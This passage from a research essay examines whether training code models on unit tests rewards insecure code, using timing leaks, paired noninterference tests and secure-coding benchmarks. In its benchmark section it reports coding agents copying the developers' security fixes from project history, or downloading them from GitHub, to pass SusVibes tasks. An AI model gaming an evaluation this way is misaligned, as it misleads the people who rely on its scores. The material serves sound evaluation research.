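Real training differs from the theorem in ways that can shift these odds. Some developers, including Ye, Liu and colleagues in *Themis*, drop the penalty. Without it, if five of the six passing programs exit early, the update reinforces the early exit five times and the full comparison once, so whichever version is already more common tends to become more common still. The model also uses the same weights for every task, so an update on one task can change what it writes for another.

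If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests, rewards soon approached 1 and the model barely changed. Once all eight PIN-checking programs pass, the tests have no further influence on whether the code leaks.

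A speed bonus, by contrast, gives the leaky early-exit version the higher advantage, and even a tiny bonus can matter. Suppose all eight programs, four of each kind, pass with a reward of 1, and the early-exit programs get a bonus of 0.1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the early-exit programs and −1 for the others. With a bonus of 0.001 the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

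Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proved a version of this for groups in which every attempt fails, and found that it ruined training in experiments. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator and got a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. With the bonus scaled by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, they ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those trained without one.

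Developers have reasons to reward speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added execution time to the reward for programming-contest problems. With this reward, their largest model wrote programs that were correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions in 50.4% of attempts, compared with 30.7% when they rewarded only correctness. Contest problems involve no secrets, so this experiment doesn't show that such training makes timing leaks more common.

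A reward for speed would probably not favour programs that leak a four-digit PIN through their running time, since the time saved is far too small to measure reliably. When Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, the programs' speed rankings moved by 41 percentage points on average. The danger is greater with long inputs or a bonus that counts instructions. Recording the time then makes matters worse, because the reward favours fast programs without checking whether their running time depends on a secret.

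### Channels the harness does not record

Programs that return correct answers but leak information through their running time are common enough to have their own entry, *CWE-208*, in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the research organization MITRE. The entry lists real cases, including a router whose password check stopped at the first wrong character, an FTP server whose response time depended on whether a username existed, and a Java framework that used ordinary string comparison to check message signatures. Any of these functions could pass a unit test on every input.

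Secrets also leak through text other than the returned answer. MITRE's *CWE-209* covers error messages that contain sensitive information, and *CWE-532* covers sensitive information in log files. For example, a PIN check might correctly return False but also print "expected 1234, got 0000" as a debugging message. The harness from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* would capture that line without scoring it and give the full reward.

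This leak is much easier to catch than the early exit, because the developers can plant a random secret and search the captured text for it. To catch the early exit, they need a reliable timing measurement and a second run to compare it with.

Professional security testing has the same limitation. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack without detecting it. A tool that checks for buffer overflows won't detect a user gaining privileges they shouldn't have. Any statistical guarantee from a fuzzing campaign therefore covers only the kinds of failure the harness can detect.

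### Inputs the tests do not reach

Training tests also miss many ordinary mistakes, even though the harness records the answers. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,854 distinct patches that a 9-billion-parameter model had written for SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks from open-source projects. All the patches passed every test for their tasks, but at least 26.1% were wrong. One patch, for the data library pandas, ignored one of the function's arguments.

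Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. They could not settle another 37.3% of the patches either way, so the count may miss some wrong patches. It may also include some correct ones, since two human reviewers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed with the verdict on only 10 and the other on 12.

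They also turned their counterexamples into 493 new tests and trained with them. The reward on the affected tasks fell by about 13 percentage points, but the model's behaviour hardly changed. In the two pairs of runs they could compare, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the model trained without them. A reward that distinguishes right from wrong makes it possible for a model to learn the difference, but a short training run may not be enough. Arctic-SWE, which strengthened the tests of many more tasks, did report better models.

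Tests for programming contests have similar gaps. Ye and colleagues had language models write faulty solutions to problems from the TACO dataset, and the original tests caught 89.3% of them. Tests from the best version of their generator caught 95.6%. Another dataset, CodeContests+, has around 100 tests for each of its 11,636 problems. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that many of these tests resemble one another, and that a more varied set of about 200 per problem let fewer wrong programs through.

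Such gaps can damage the model as well as individual programs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that performance deteriorated when problems with weak tests were deliberately mixed into the training data. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow. If so, rewarding careless code on one problem leads the model to write careless code on others.

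### What a clean test record is worth

Security faults can be much rarer than these mistakes. Suppose a login function takes a 32-bit number and reveals the stored password for one particular value. The number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A hundred random tests have about a one in 43 million chance of including the bad value, and a million tests have about a 0.02% chance. A tester needs about three billion random tests for an even chance of finding it.

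By the earlier bound, the expected rewards of this function and a clean one differ by at most 0.00023, even with a million tests. This calculation applies only when inputs are chosen without reading the code or tracking which parts of it have run. A tester who reads the code might spot the special value immediately, and fuzzers that track which parts have run can do better than blind guessing.

A tester who runs n independent random tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the program's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the program fails on a share δ of inputs, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once δ is larger than about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the limit is about three in a million.

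A failure rate of three in a million may be good enough for a program whose users behave like the tests. It does not protect against an attacker, who chooses inputs because they cause failures. With 2³² possible inputs, that rate allows almost 13,000 failing inputs, and the attacker needs only one. An attacker who already knows a failing input succeeds on the first try, however small the failure rate.

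The 3/n limit also depends on the harness detecting every failure. The step count of the early-exit PIN check reveals something about the PIN on nearly every wrong guess, but a million tests of the check would all pass. A careless tester might wrongly conclude that it fails at most three times in a million.

The 3/n limit assumes that the program was fixed before the tests were drawn, so training weakens it further. If a developer tries 1,000 programs and picks one that passes, there are 1,000 chances for a bad program to pass by luck. To be 95% confident that no program above the limit passed, the developer has to raise the limit from 3/n to about 9.9/n (the natural logarithm of 20,000, divided by n). Once a model has trained on the same tests for many rounds, its success on them no longer counts as a fresh sample.

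Researchers disagree about how much more they can infer from a clean test record. Böhme quotes Rushby's comparison of software with a bridge, which engineers can test at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly. Software can behave completely differently on neighbouring inputs, so Rushby saw little reason to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones.

Böhme is more hopeful and borrows a method from ecology. If ecologists have seen many species only once, there are probably many more to discover. Similarly, a tester can count the program behaviours that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of tests. If no test has exposed an error, the result estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next test will.

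*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is sceptical of a related method, which estimates the number of vulnerabilities the way ecologists estimate a lake's fish population, by catching fish twice and counting the overlap. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and program outputs lack the statistical independence that the method requires. On this view, even 300 hours of fuzzing without a discovery is weak evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain. Böhme's method avoids some of these problems by counting behaviours such as which branches ran. But it still estimates the chance that the next generated input will cause a failure, and attackers don't choose inputs the way a fuzzer generates them.

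### When correct answers are enough

A program that is correct on every input is also secure if its specification uses only the public input and the facts the program may release to determine everything an outsider can observe, as in the single-run rules described earlier. In that case, better functional tests are all we need.

The rogue payroll program from earlier is the strongest example in support of the objection. It prints 2 instead of the true average of 2.5, so it fails a unit test in a single run, and a programmer could write that test without thinking about secrecy.

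The PIN check shows where the objection fails. Its specification determines the answer, and both versions reveal only what they should through that answer. But the specification doesn't cover the number of steps, so a program can meet it fully and still leak information through the number of steps it takes. Böhme remarks about proofs that a program is correct only relative to its specification.

A program can also leak secrets through a choice the specification leaves open. Suppose a function must return a list of customers, in any order. A program that sorts them by their secret account balances meets this requirement. A sensible test will ignore the order, so the program passes even though the recorded answer itself contains the leak.

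Sometimes the specification requires the leak. If the tests for a login page expect the two different error messages described earlier, a program that reveals who has an account gets full reward, while a safer program that gives the same message in both cases fails. The reward then distinguishes the two programs but favours the less secure one, and better coverage would only make it do so more consistently.

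### How far the argument reaches

Equal rewards give the model no direct reason to prefer either version of the PIN check, so which one it writes depends largely on what it learned beforehand and what carries over from other tasks. Learning to avoid crashes might lead it to write fewer buffer overflows, and learning to save time might lead it to write more early exits. Training on tests could therefore make code more or less secure. Only experiments can show which effects are larger and whether security declines as test scores keep rising.

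The argument also does not apply when the reward uses more than the records of test runs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines test results with a penalty from Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. The two PIN checks have different source code, so a reward computed from the source can in principle distinguish them without running either. Whether it does depends on the analyzer's rules.

Reinforcement learning allows a reward to compare runs. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to satisfy hyperproperties written in a logic called HyperLTL. Its formulas can begin with a phrase such as "for every run there is another run", followed by a condition on how the two runs develop over time. In one example, a firefighter and a medic must put out fires and rescue victims while staying within two grid cells of each other.

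HypRL first replaces each "there is another run" in the condition with a function that produces the second run from the first. It then scores how well the combined runs meet the condition. If a distance must always be less than 3, a pair of runs whose greatest distance is 2 scores 1, and a pair that reaches 4 scores −1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores as rewards.

A high average score for a hyperproperty doesn't guarantee that the agents satisfy it. In one test, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On one map, HypRL's agents needed about 23 steps, compared with 33 for a method that blocks unsafe moves, and neither method had any collisions. On another map, HypRL's agents were also much faster, but they collided about once in every two trials, while the blocking method prevented all collisions.

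Hsu and colleagues score runs made up of the agents' own movements. When a language model writes code, its run is the writing of the program, but noninterference concerns what happens when someone runs that program later. A code model could get a similar reward if the harness ran each program it wrote with two different secrets.

For the PIN check, the condition could be that the step counts of two wrong guesses differ by less than 1. The all-digits version would always score 1. With the guess 0000, the early exit's step counts differ by one on the PINs 1234 and 0234, which would score 0, and by three on the PINs 1234 and 0001, which would score −2.

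## Experiments with tests that compare two runs

A developer can answer this argument with a harness that runs each program twice with different secrets and compares what an outsider would see. The two PIN checks can then get different rewards. Two well-chosen runs are enough to expose any violation of noninterference that the harness can observe. Choosing those runs is difficult, and most experiments with such tests are about how to do it.

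### A paired test of the PIN check

A paired test has four steps:

1. Choose one public input and two secrets.
2. Discard the choice if the secrets differ in a fact that the program may release.
3. Run the program once with each secret and the same public input.
4. Compare everything an outsider could observe. Any difference is a leak.

For the PIN check, this takes only a few lines of Python. As before, `check` returns the answer and the number of steps.

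```python
import random

def random_pin():
    return f"{random.randrange(10000):04d}"

def paired_test(check, pairs=20):
    for _ in range(pairs):
        pin_a, pin_b, guess = random_pin(), random_pin(), random_pin()
        if (pin_a == guess) != (pin_b == guess):
            continue    # the program may reveal this difference
        if check(pin_a, guess) != check(pin_b, guess):
            return False
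    return True
```

The test requires a PIN check to take the same number of steps in both runs. It contains no expected output and, unlike a rule for single runs, doesn't fix how many steps a safe check should take. However, a function that always returns False after one step also passes, so paired tests have to be used together with functional tests.

With the early exit, comparing a random PIN with a random guess takes one step 90% of the time, two steps 9%, three steps 0.9% and four steps 0.1%. Two random PINs therefore give equal counts with probability 0.9² + 0.09² + 0.009² + 0.001², or about 0.818. All 20 pairs give equal counts with probability 0.818²⁰, or about 2%, so the test detects the early exit about 98% of the time, while the version that checks all digits always passes.

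A tester who chooses the inputs more carefully needs fewer pairs. Suppose the guess matches the first PIN except in the last digit. The first run then takes four steps. The second run uses a random PIN and 99.9% of the time takes fewer steps, so one pair is nearly always enough.

The choice of inputs matters even more when the program is allowed to release something complicated. The payroll program is allowed to publish the average salary. Two random lists of salaries almost never have the same average, so a harness that drew both at random would discard nearly every pair. If the harness shuffles the first list to get the second, the averages always match, and the rogue program fails the test as soon as a shuffle puts a different salary first.

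Comparing runs does not help a tester reach a rare trigger. One example is the login function that reveals the stored password for one particular 32-bit number. Twenty random pairs have about a one in 215 million chance of including that number, which is no better than twenty ordinary tests.

A leak may also appear only with a rare secret. In one example that Blackwell and colleagues use, the output depends on the secret only when the public number is a multiple of 10, and even then it distinguishes only one secret in 65,537 from the rest. About one in 330,000 random pairs of runs exposes the leak.

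Randomness causes a different problem, because two runs of a program that uses random numbers can differ without any leak. The tester can give both runs the same random numbers, but this doesn't always work. For example, a program might encrypt a secret bit by flipping it whenever a random key bit is 1. An outsider who doesn't know the key sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks. But if both runs use the same key, the secrets 0 and 1 give different outputs, and the safe program fails the test. For such programs, the tester has to run the program many times on each secret, with a fresh key each time, and compare how often each output appears.

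### Finding planted bugs with random tests

In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2015) measured how much the choice of tests matters. They simulated simple computers that label every value as secret or public and should prevent any program from leaking secrets. They planted bugs in the labeling rules, one at a time, and timed how long QuickCheck, a random testing tool, took to find each one. Each test paired a random program with a copy that had different secret values, because two independently generated programs would almost never agree on everything public.

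One faulty rule ignored the label on a memory address. A four-instruction program exposes the fault by storing the public number 1 at an address that depends on a secret. If the memory has two cells that start at 0, one run ends with 1 and 0, and the other with 0 and 1. All these values are labeled "public", although their positions reveal the secret.

On the first machine, Hriţcu and colleagues planted six bugs and gave QuickCheck up to five minutes to find each one. The table shows the results as they improved how it generated programs. Each row after the first adds an improvement to the row above. The last column gives the average time to find a bug that labelled the sum of a secret and a public number as public.

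| How QuickCheck built programs | Average steps per run | Tests per second | Bugs found | Time to find the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose every instruction with equal probability | 0.47 | 24,129 | 4 | 83 s |
| Favoured instructions that add data or halt | 2.69 | 11,466 | 4 | 5.3 s |
| Added short sequences that make sense together | 3.86 | 8,541 | 6 | 0.56 s |
| Favoured valid memory addresses | 4.22 | 7,915 | 6 | 0.03 s |
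| Ran the program while building it, to avoid crashes | 11.6 | 3,284 | 6 | 0.0009 s |

The simplest method ran the most tests, but its programs usually crashed before doing anything, often because they tried to use data that wasn't there. A test counted only if both runs halted normally, so 79% of its tests didn't count. The best method ran about a seventh as many tests per second, but only 4% of them didn't count, and it found the wrong label almost 100,000 times sooner.

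The choice of what to compare made a similar difference. On a second machine, which added jumps and procedure calls, one bug let a program delete the address it was supposed to return to. When the test compared only the final contents of memory, QuickCheck did not find this bug in five minutes. QuickCheck found it in 52 seconds when the test compared everything public at the end, and in 16 seconds when the runs could also start from arbitrary states. Comparing the runs at every public step reduced the time to 1.8 seconds. The fastest version compared very small machines after a single step and took 0.4 milliseconds.

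This last version tests the unwinding theorem's conditions on single steps. To use it, someone first has to decide which intermediate states should look the same to an outsider. Hriţcu and colleagues describe this decision as the most creative part of a full security proof.

They then built a more realistic machine with registers and memory that programs can allocate as they run. The weakest comparison missed many of the bugs planted in this machine, while the best found all of them in an average of 60 milliseconds. Across the machines, their methods found more than 45 bugs.

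Finally, they proved that the realistic machine satisfies noninterference. The proof revealed no errors in the machine's rules, but it exposed a serious flaw in their definition of which states look the same. Testing had missed this flaw because an error in the code that generated random states hid it.

### Covering pairs of assignments

Ordinary testers often track which lines of a program their tests have executed. Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024), in *Hypertesting of Programs*, extend this idea to pairs of runs. Here is a slightly simplified version of their example, where `key` is secret and `log` is public:

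```python
if key == 0:
    log = key + 5    # A
elif log == 0:
    log = 5          # B
elif key > 6:
    log = key        # C
else:
    log = 0          # D
```

If `log` starts at 6, it ends at 5 when the key is 0 and at 0 when the key is 1, so the program leaks. Two runs expose a leak only if they leave different values in `log`, so a tester can aim for particular pairs of assignments, one in each run.

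The four assignments make 16 ordered pairs, but only four combinations are worth trying: A with C, A with D, C with C, and C with D. A with B is useless because both set `log` to 5. B with D is impossible because both runs must have the same public input, but B requires `log` to start at 0 and D requires it to start at another value.

Hypercoverage is the share of useful pairs that the tests have reached. No tool can list the useful pairs exactly for every program, so Pasqua and colleagues approximate the list. Even full hypercoverage doesn't prove that a program is safe, since two runs can reach a useful pair and happen to leave the same value.

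They built two tools for Java programs. HyperFuzz tries random pairs of inputs. HyperEvo keeps the pairs that come closest to an uncovered target, then mixes and changes them to make new ones. It measures closeness by how many branches separate a run from its target and how much the values in the deciding condition would have to change to send the run the other way. For example, a key of 3 is closer to reaching assignment A than a key of 3,000.

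Pasqua and colleagues tested both tools on 34 small programs, 14 leaky and 20 safe, and allowed 2,000 calls to the tested method for each program. They compared the results with those of Phosphor, a taint tracker.

| Tool | Leaky programs detected, of 14 | False alarms, of 20 safe programs |
|---|---|---|
| HyperEvo | 14 | 0 |
| HyperFuzz | 12 | 0 |
| Phosphor | 9 | 1 |

HyperFuzz missed two leaks that only particular secret values trigger. In the two programs with these leaks, it covered 67% and 62% of the target pairs, while HyperEvo covered 100% and 97%. Phosphor missed the same two leaks and three more in which the secret affects the output through a branch or a loop without being copied. Its false alarm came from a program that copies a secret into a public variable but first removes the part of the number that contains information. HyperFuzz and HyperEvo avoid such false alarms because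 they report a leak only when two outputs differ.

HyperEvo's perfect score comes from a small and fairly easy test. Pasqua and colleagues selected programs their tools could handle, which excluded, for example, programs with exceptions. A search guided by closeness should also do better than random testing on some rare triggers, such as a login function that checks for one specific number. But closeness would not help if the function compared a hash of the input with a stored value, because similar inputs have unrelated hashes.

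### Measuring how much leaks

Every useful PIN check reveals something about the PIN, and Blackwell and colleagues designed NIFuzz to estimate how much a program reveals. It searches for a public input for which the output depends on the secret, then tries many secrets with that input and counts the different outputs. If there are N, a single run can reveal up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. NIFuzz also estimates the average amount revealed per run.

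NIFuzz examines only a program's output, but the same arithmetic works for step counts. For a given guess, an outsider watching the early-exit PIN check can see five outcomes: wrong after one, two, three or four steps, or right after four. The check therefore reveals at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. The all-digits version has two outcomes, so it reveals at most one bit. On average, a guess at a random PIN reveals about 0.52 bits with the early exit and 0.0015 bits with the full comparison, because the result of the full comparison is almost always "wrong".

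Counting outputs is impractical for large leaks, since measuring a 30-bit leak would take more than a billion different outputs. For these leaks, NIFuzz flips bits of the secret and records which output bits change. It also treats leftover data in memory as a secret by filling unused memory with one pattern for the first run and the opposite pattern for the second. This lets it measure leaks from bugs like Heartbleed.

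Blackwell and colleagues ran NIFuzz on 14 leaky programs, ten times each, for 12 hours per run. Eight of these programs contained real, catalogued vulnerabilities, and the largest had about 279,000 lines of code. NIFuzz detected every leak, though not in every run. For five of the eight real vulnerabilities, the median estimate from flipping bits was exactly right. For Heartbleed, the median estimate was 55,495 bytes, and the true maximum is about 65,535. NIFuzz found no leak in at least one of the ten Heartbleed runs.

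### Forecasting what more testing would find

DifFuzz, another tool for Java, searches for the public input and the two secrets that give the largest difference in running time. It counts instructions instead of using a clock, so other activity on the machine doesn't affect the result. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how much larger the difference would get if DifFuzz kept running, which could help a tester who has found only small differences decide whether to continue.

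Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that forecasts rare extremes from the largest values seen so far. The forecaster sets a high threshold and keeps only the differences above it. Under fairly general conditions, the amount t by which they exceed the threshold approximately follows this distribution:

P(excess ≤ t) = 1 − (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The number σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the differences have an upper limit, whereas if it is positive, very large differences remain fairly likely and forecasts are unreliable. After estimating both numbers from the data, the forecaster can calculate, for example, the largest difference to expect in the next 20,000 tries.

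Baez and colleagues demonstrate the method on an early-exit string comparison from Apache WSS4J, a Java security library. After 3,226 tries, the largest difference was 69 instructions, and only 13 differences exceeded the threshold. They forecast 73 instructions for the next 20,000 tries, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 to 99. DifFuzz then found a difference of 96, so the forecast was about a quarter too low, though 96 was just inside the interval.

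The average forecast was too low on six of 14 benchmarks, by up to 19%. It was too high on all nine larger tests based on real Java software, by 33% to 207%. A high forecast is the safer mistake, but these errors are large enough that the method is better for deciding when to stop testing than for certifying that a leak is small.

Baez and colleagues also stress that they forecast only what the same search would find, which may be far below the program's true worst case. If the search never reaches a leak's rare trigger, the recorded differences contain no trace of the leak to extrapolate from.

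### Requirements that call for another run

No finite number of runs can refute generalized noninterference, because the property requires certain runs to exist, and a run that hasn't been observed may still be possible. For example, if a program displays its secret bit, runs alone can't establish that it will never display 1 when the secret is 0.

The program's code can establish it. Correnson, Nießen and colleagues (2024), in *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution*, use a technique that runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs and records the conditions for each path through the code. Here the result is the formula "displayed bit = secret", which rules out the missing run. (The symbols ∀∃ in the title stand for "for every run there exists another".)

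For each path through the program, the tool writes a formula stating that no path leads to the required run. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check whether some input follows the path being examined and makes the formula true. If so, that input is a counterexample, and the formula shows why no matching run exists.

The tool found 14 of 15 known violations in an existing set of small programs, each in less than 0.2 seconds. It failed on a program that could run forever without reaching the point where the tool compares runs. Correnson and colleagues also wrote harder examples, including two that leak a PIN. The tool needed 11 combinations of paths and 0.27 seconds for one, and 248 combinations and 5.3 seconds for the other.

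The number of paths can double with every branch, which makes large programs difficult to analyze. In another pair of examples, going from 1,024 to 2,048 combinations increased the time from 5.6 to 10.9 seconds. Hriţcu and colleagues also had trouble with symbolic execution. They tried KLEE, a well-known symbolic execution tool, on one of their simulated machines without special preparation, and it found only the simplest of the planted bugs.

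A tester can replace the search through all the paths with an ordinary test by supplying a rule that constructs the missing run. For the program that encrypts a secret bit with a random key bit, suppose the secret was 0 in one run and the outsider saw 1 in another. To meet the requirement, the program must have a third run with secret 0 and output 1. The rule is to choose the key that turns the required secret into the required output, so the key here is 1. The harness runs the program with that secret and key and checks the output.

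*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* uses constructed runs to monitor systems, and HypRL's functions play the same role in training. The method's weakness is that a failed test doesn't prove that the program violates the requirement. The rule may have picked the wrong key, and another might have produced the required output.

### What a paired test would change in training

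If a program earns a reward of 1 only when it passes both its unit tests and a paired test, only the three all-digits programs among the eight PIN checks in the earlier example earn it. The exception is the about 2% of cases in which 20 random pairs miss an early exit. The advantage of the early-exit programs falls from 0.577 to −0.775, and the advantage of the all-digits programs rises from 0.577 to 1.291. The update therefore favours the safe version, which unit tests alone could not achieve.

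This reward also removes the danger of a speed bonus for the PIN check, provided that only programs passing the paired test can earn the bonus. But it scores a working but leaky program no higher than a broken one. If every attempt at a harder problem either leaks or gives wrong answers, the model learns nothing from that problem. Giving working but leaky programs half the reward would avoid this. In the group of eight, the advantages would then be 1.12 for the safe programs, −0.16 for the leaky ones and −1.44 for the broken ones.

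Testing small functions this way takes little extra computing. In Li and colleagues' training loop, which has 1,024 programs per round, twenty pairs per program would add about 31 million short runs in total. More thorough searches need far more computing. HyperEvo's budget of 2,000 calls per program comes to about two million calls per round, and a 12-hour NIFuzz run for each program would take more than 12,000 hours of processor time per round.

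The time people must spend preparing tasks may be a bigger obstacle. For every training task, someone has to mark which inputs are secret, give the harness a way to set them and state what the program may release. Pasqua and colleagues copied the labels for their 34 programs by hand from a benchmark that already included them. Blackwell and colleagues call it extremely time-consuming to prepare large programs with many users for this kind of testing. Developers could have a language model do the work, but if it mistakenly labels a secret as public, the harness never varies that input, and a program that leaks it gets full reward.

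Even with perfect labels, random pairs of runs would almost never trigger a leak that occurs for only one number, like the one in the login function. Training on this reward would make early exits rare but would barely change the odds of the model writing such a hidden leak rather than safe code.

These experiments measured detection rates on software that people wrote, usually with a known or planted leak. A paired test used as a reward would probably become less effective during training, because training would first remove the leaks it catches most easily, leaving those it seldom finds.

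## Measurements of generated code that passes its functional tests

To find out how often working code is also secure, researchers give a model programming tasks and run two sets of tests on each program it writes. Functional tests check that the program does what the task requires, and security tests check for particular flaws. The functional score is the share of tasks on which the program passes the functional tests, and the security score is the share on which it passes both sets. Dividing the security score by the functional score gives the share of programs passing the functional tests in which the security tests find no flaws.

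Researchers need functional and security results for the same program. Dai, Xu and Tao point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* that a model judged on security alone can do well by writing simple code that ignores the task. They also compared static analyzers, which many earlier studies used in place of security tests, and found that the tools often gave conflicting results on generated code.

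### Features that people once got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from security fixes in open-source Python projects. For each fix, they took the version of the project just before it, which worked but had the flaw. They then used AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, run commands and edit code. One agent deleted the feature containing the flaw, and another wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested has to write the missing feature.

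The project's developers added the security tests along with their fix, and the agent never sees them. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. The current benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines in projects averaging 236,000 lines.

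One task, from the content management system Wagtail, is to write a function that turns an editor's link into HTML. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 copied the link's address straight into the page. Ordinary links worked, but an editor could store an address beginning with "javascript:", which would run the editor's code in the browser of an administrator who clicked it.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent framework had the best functional score, 57.0%, but its security score was 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. The prompt already told the agent to follow good security practice. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the security score only to 15.1%, and the functional score fell slightly.

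Newer models write working code far more often. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark in three frameworks. These are its scores before they added their own security feedback, which raised them by a few points:

| Framework | Functional score | Security score | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
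| OpenCode | 93.01% | 28.49% | 31% |
| Claude Code | 59.14% | 14.52% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | 54.30% | 17.74% | 33% |

In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 173 of the 186 tasks and the security standard on only 53. A developer who merged every patch that passed the functional tests would have accepted 120 that failed the security standard.

The newest scores come from Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents. Its public leaderboard counts 179 of the 200 tasks in an earlier version of SusVibes. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the September results. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest functional score, 87.2%, and the highest security score, 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%.

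### Shorter tasks and new programs

Other benchmarks, including CWEval and SecCodeBench-V2, run security tests on code that doesn't have to fit into a large existing project. CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Python, JavaScript and Go. *MACGen* (2026) describes them as code completion. SecCodeBench-V2 has 98 tasks in those languages and Java, most of them adapted from real vulnerabilities. In each, the model writes or repairs one function in a project, sometimes with a hint about security.

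Each of the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025) requires a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. For one application, a calculator, a functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" and checks that it returns 5. One attack sends "10\*\*10\*\*10", a number with ten billion zeros, to test whether the calculation ties up the server. Another sends a print command to test whether the server will run code sent by a user.

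| Benchmark | What the model writes | Weakness types | Newest security score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | A feature in a large project | 79 | 37.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| CWEval | A few lines in one file | 31 | 69.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | One function in a project | 22 | 64.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| BaxBench | A complete backend | 13 | 56.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking |

The CWEval and SecCodeBench-V2 scores are averages of Le and colleagues' results for each language, weighted by the number of tasks. A program that doesn't work also counts as a failure in the security score, so these scores alone don't give the share of working programs that are secure. For example, Opus 4.8 solved 84% of CWEval's Python tasks but only 26% of its Go tasks, and the totals don't show how many of the Go programs worked but were insecure.

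The BaxBench score is from April 2026, for prompts without any security advice. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) quotes it from the benchmark's leaderboard, along with a score of 68.6% for prompts that warned of the flaws to expect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports the secure share for three smaller BaxBench runs of 28 tasks each, also without security advice. In these runs, 17 of 26, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working programs withstood every attack (65% to 75%).

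Most working programs in these small BaxBench runs were secure, while most working patches on SusVibes are not. Compagna attributes the difference to the difficulty of fitting changes into existing code. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since SusVibes includes only tasks where a human developer's earlier version had a security flaw.

### Copied fixes and faulty tests

The largest errors in SusVibes scores came from agents that copied the developers' fix. The 200-task version included each project's history, which contained the fix. In one of Compagna's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent reached a security score of 64.0%. The agent had taken the fix from the history in 163 of the 200 tasks, and without those its score was 1.5%. When Endor Labs hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed files from GitHub. Stricter instructions and automatic checks then made such copying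 rare.

Models can also remember a fix from their training data, which is harder to prevent. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports 182 confirmed cases of copying across the leaderboard, 137 of them from recall. One patch for the Plone web system reproduced the original developers' comments about security, which appeared nowhere in the task. Endor Labs now counts such solutions as failures. This may make a score too low, because a model that remembered a fix might have found one anyway.

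Faulty tests passed some unsafe code and failed some safe code. A test for the template library Jinja accepted only the error message "Spaces are not allowed", so it rejected a patch that blocked the attack with a different message. Compagna found 21 tasks with tests this strict and left them out of the scores. For the current version of SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers review the security tests and rewrite those that might reject a safe solution.

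Other patches passed when they should have failed. SusVibes allows a certain number of failed tests on some tasks because some tests fail for unrelated reasons. On a task from the image library Pillow, which allowed three failures, a patch passed despite failing two tests, one of which was the only security test. Endor Labs has since started checking the security tests individually. Le and colleagues' scores also use such allowances, so they may include similar mistakes.

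Scores also vary by chance. Compagna ran the same agent ten times on 20 tasks, and the agent's security score ranged from 25% to 35%. Compagna's report suggests an uncertainty of at least two to three percentage points for the full benchmark.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

A fair comparison between models has to use the same agent framework. In Le and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's functional score differed by 39 points between two frameworks. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.0 had a security score of 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, a difference as large as some improvements between generations of models.

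Endor Labs' September results allow two comparisons of models, each within a single framework. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) compares three Anthropic models.

| Framework | Model | Functional score | Security score | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
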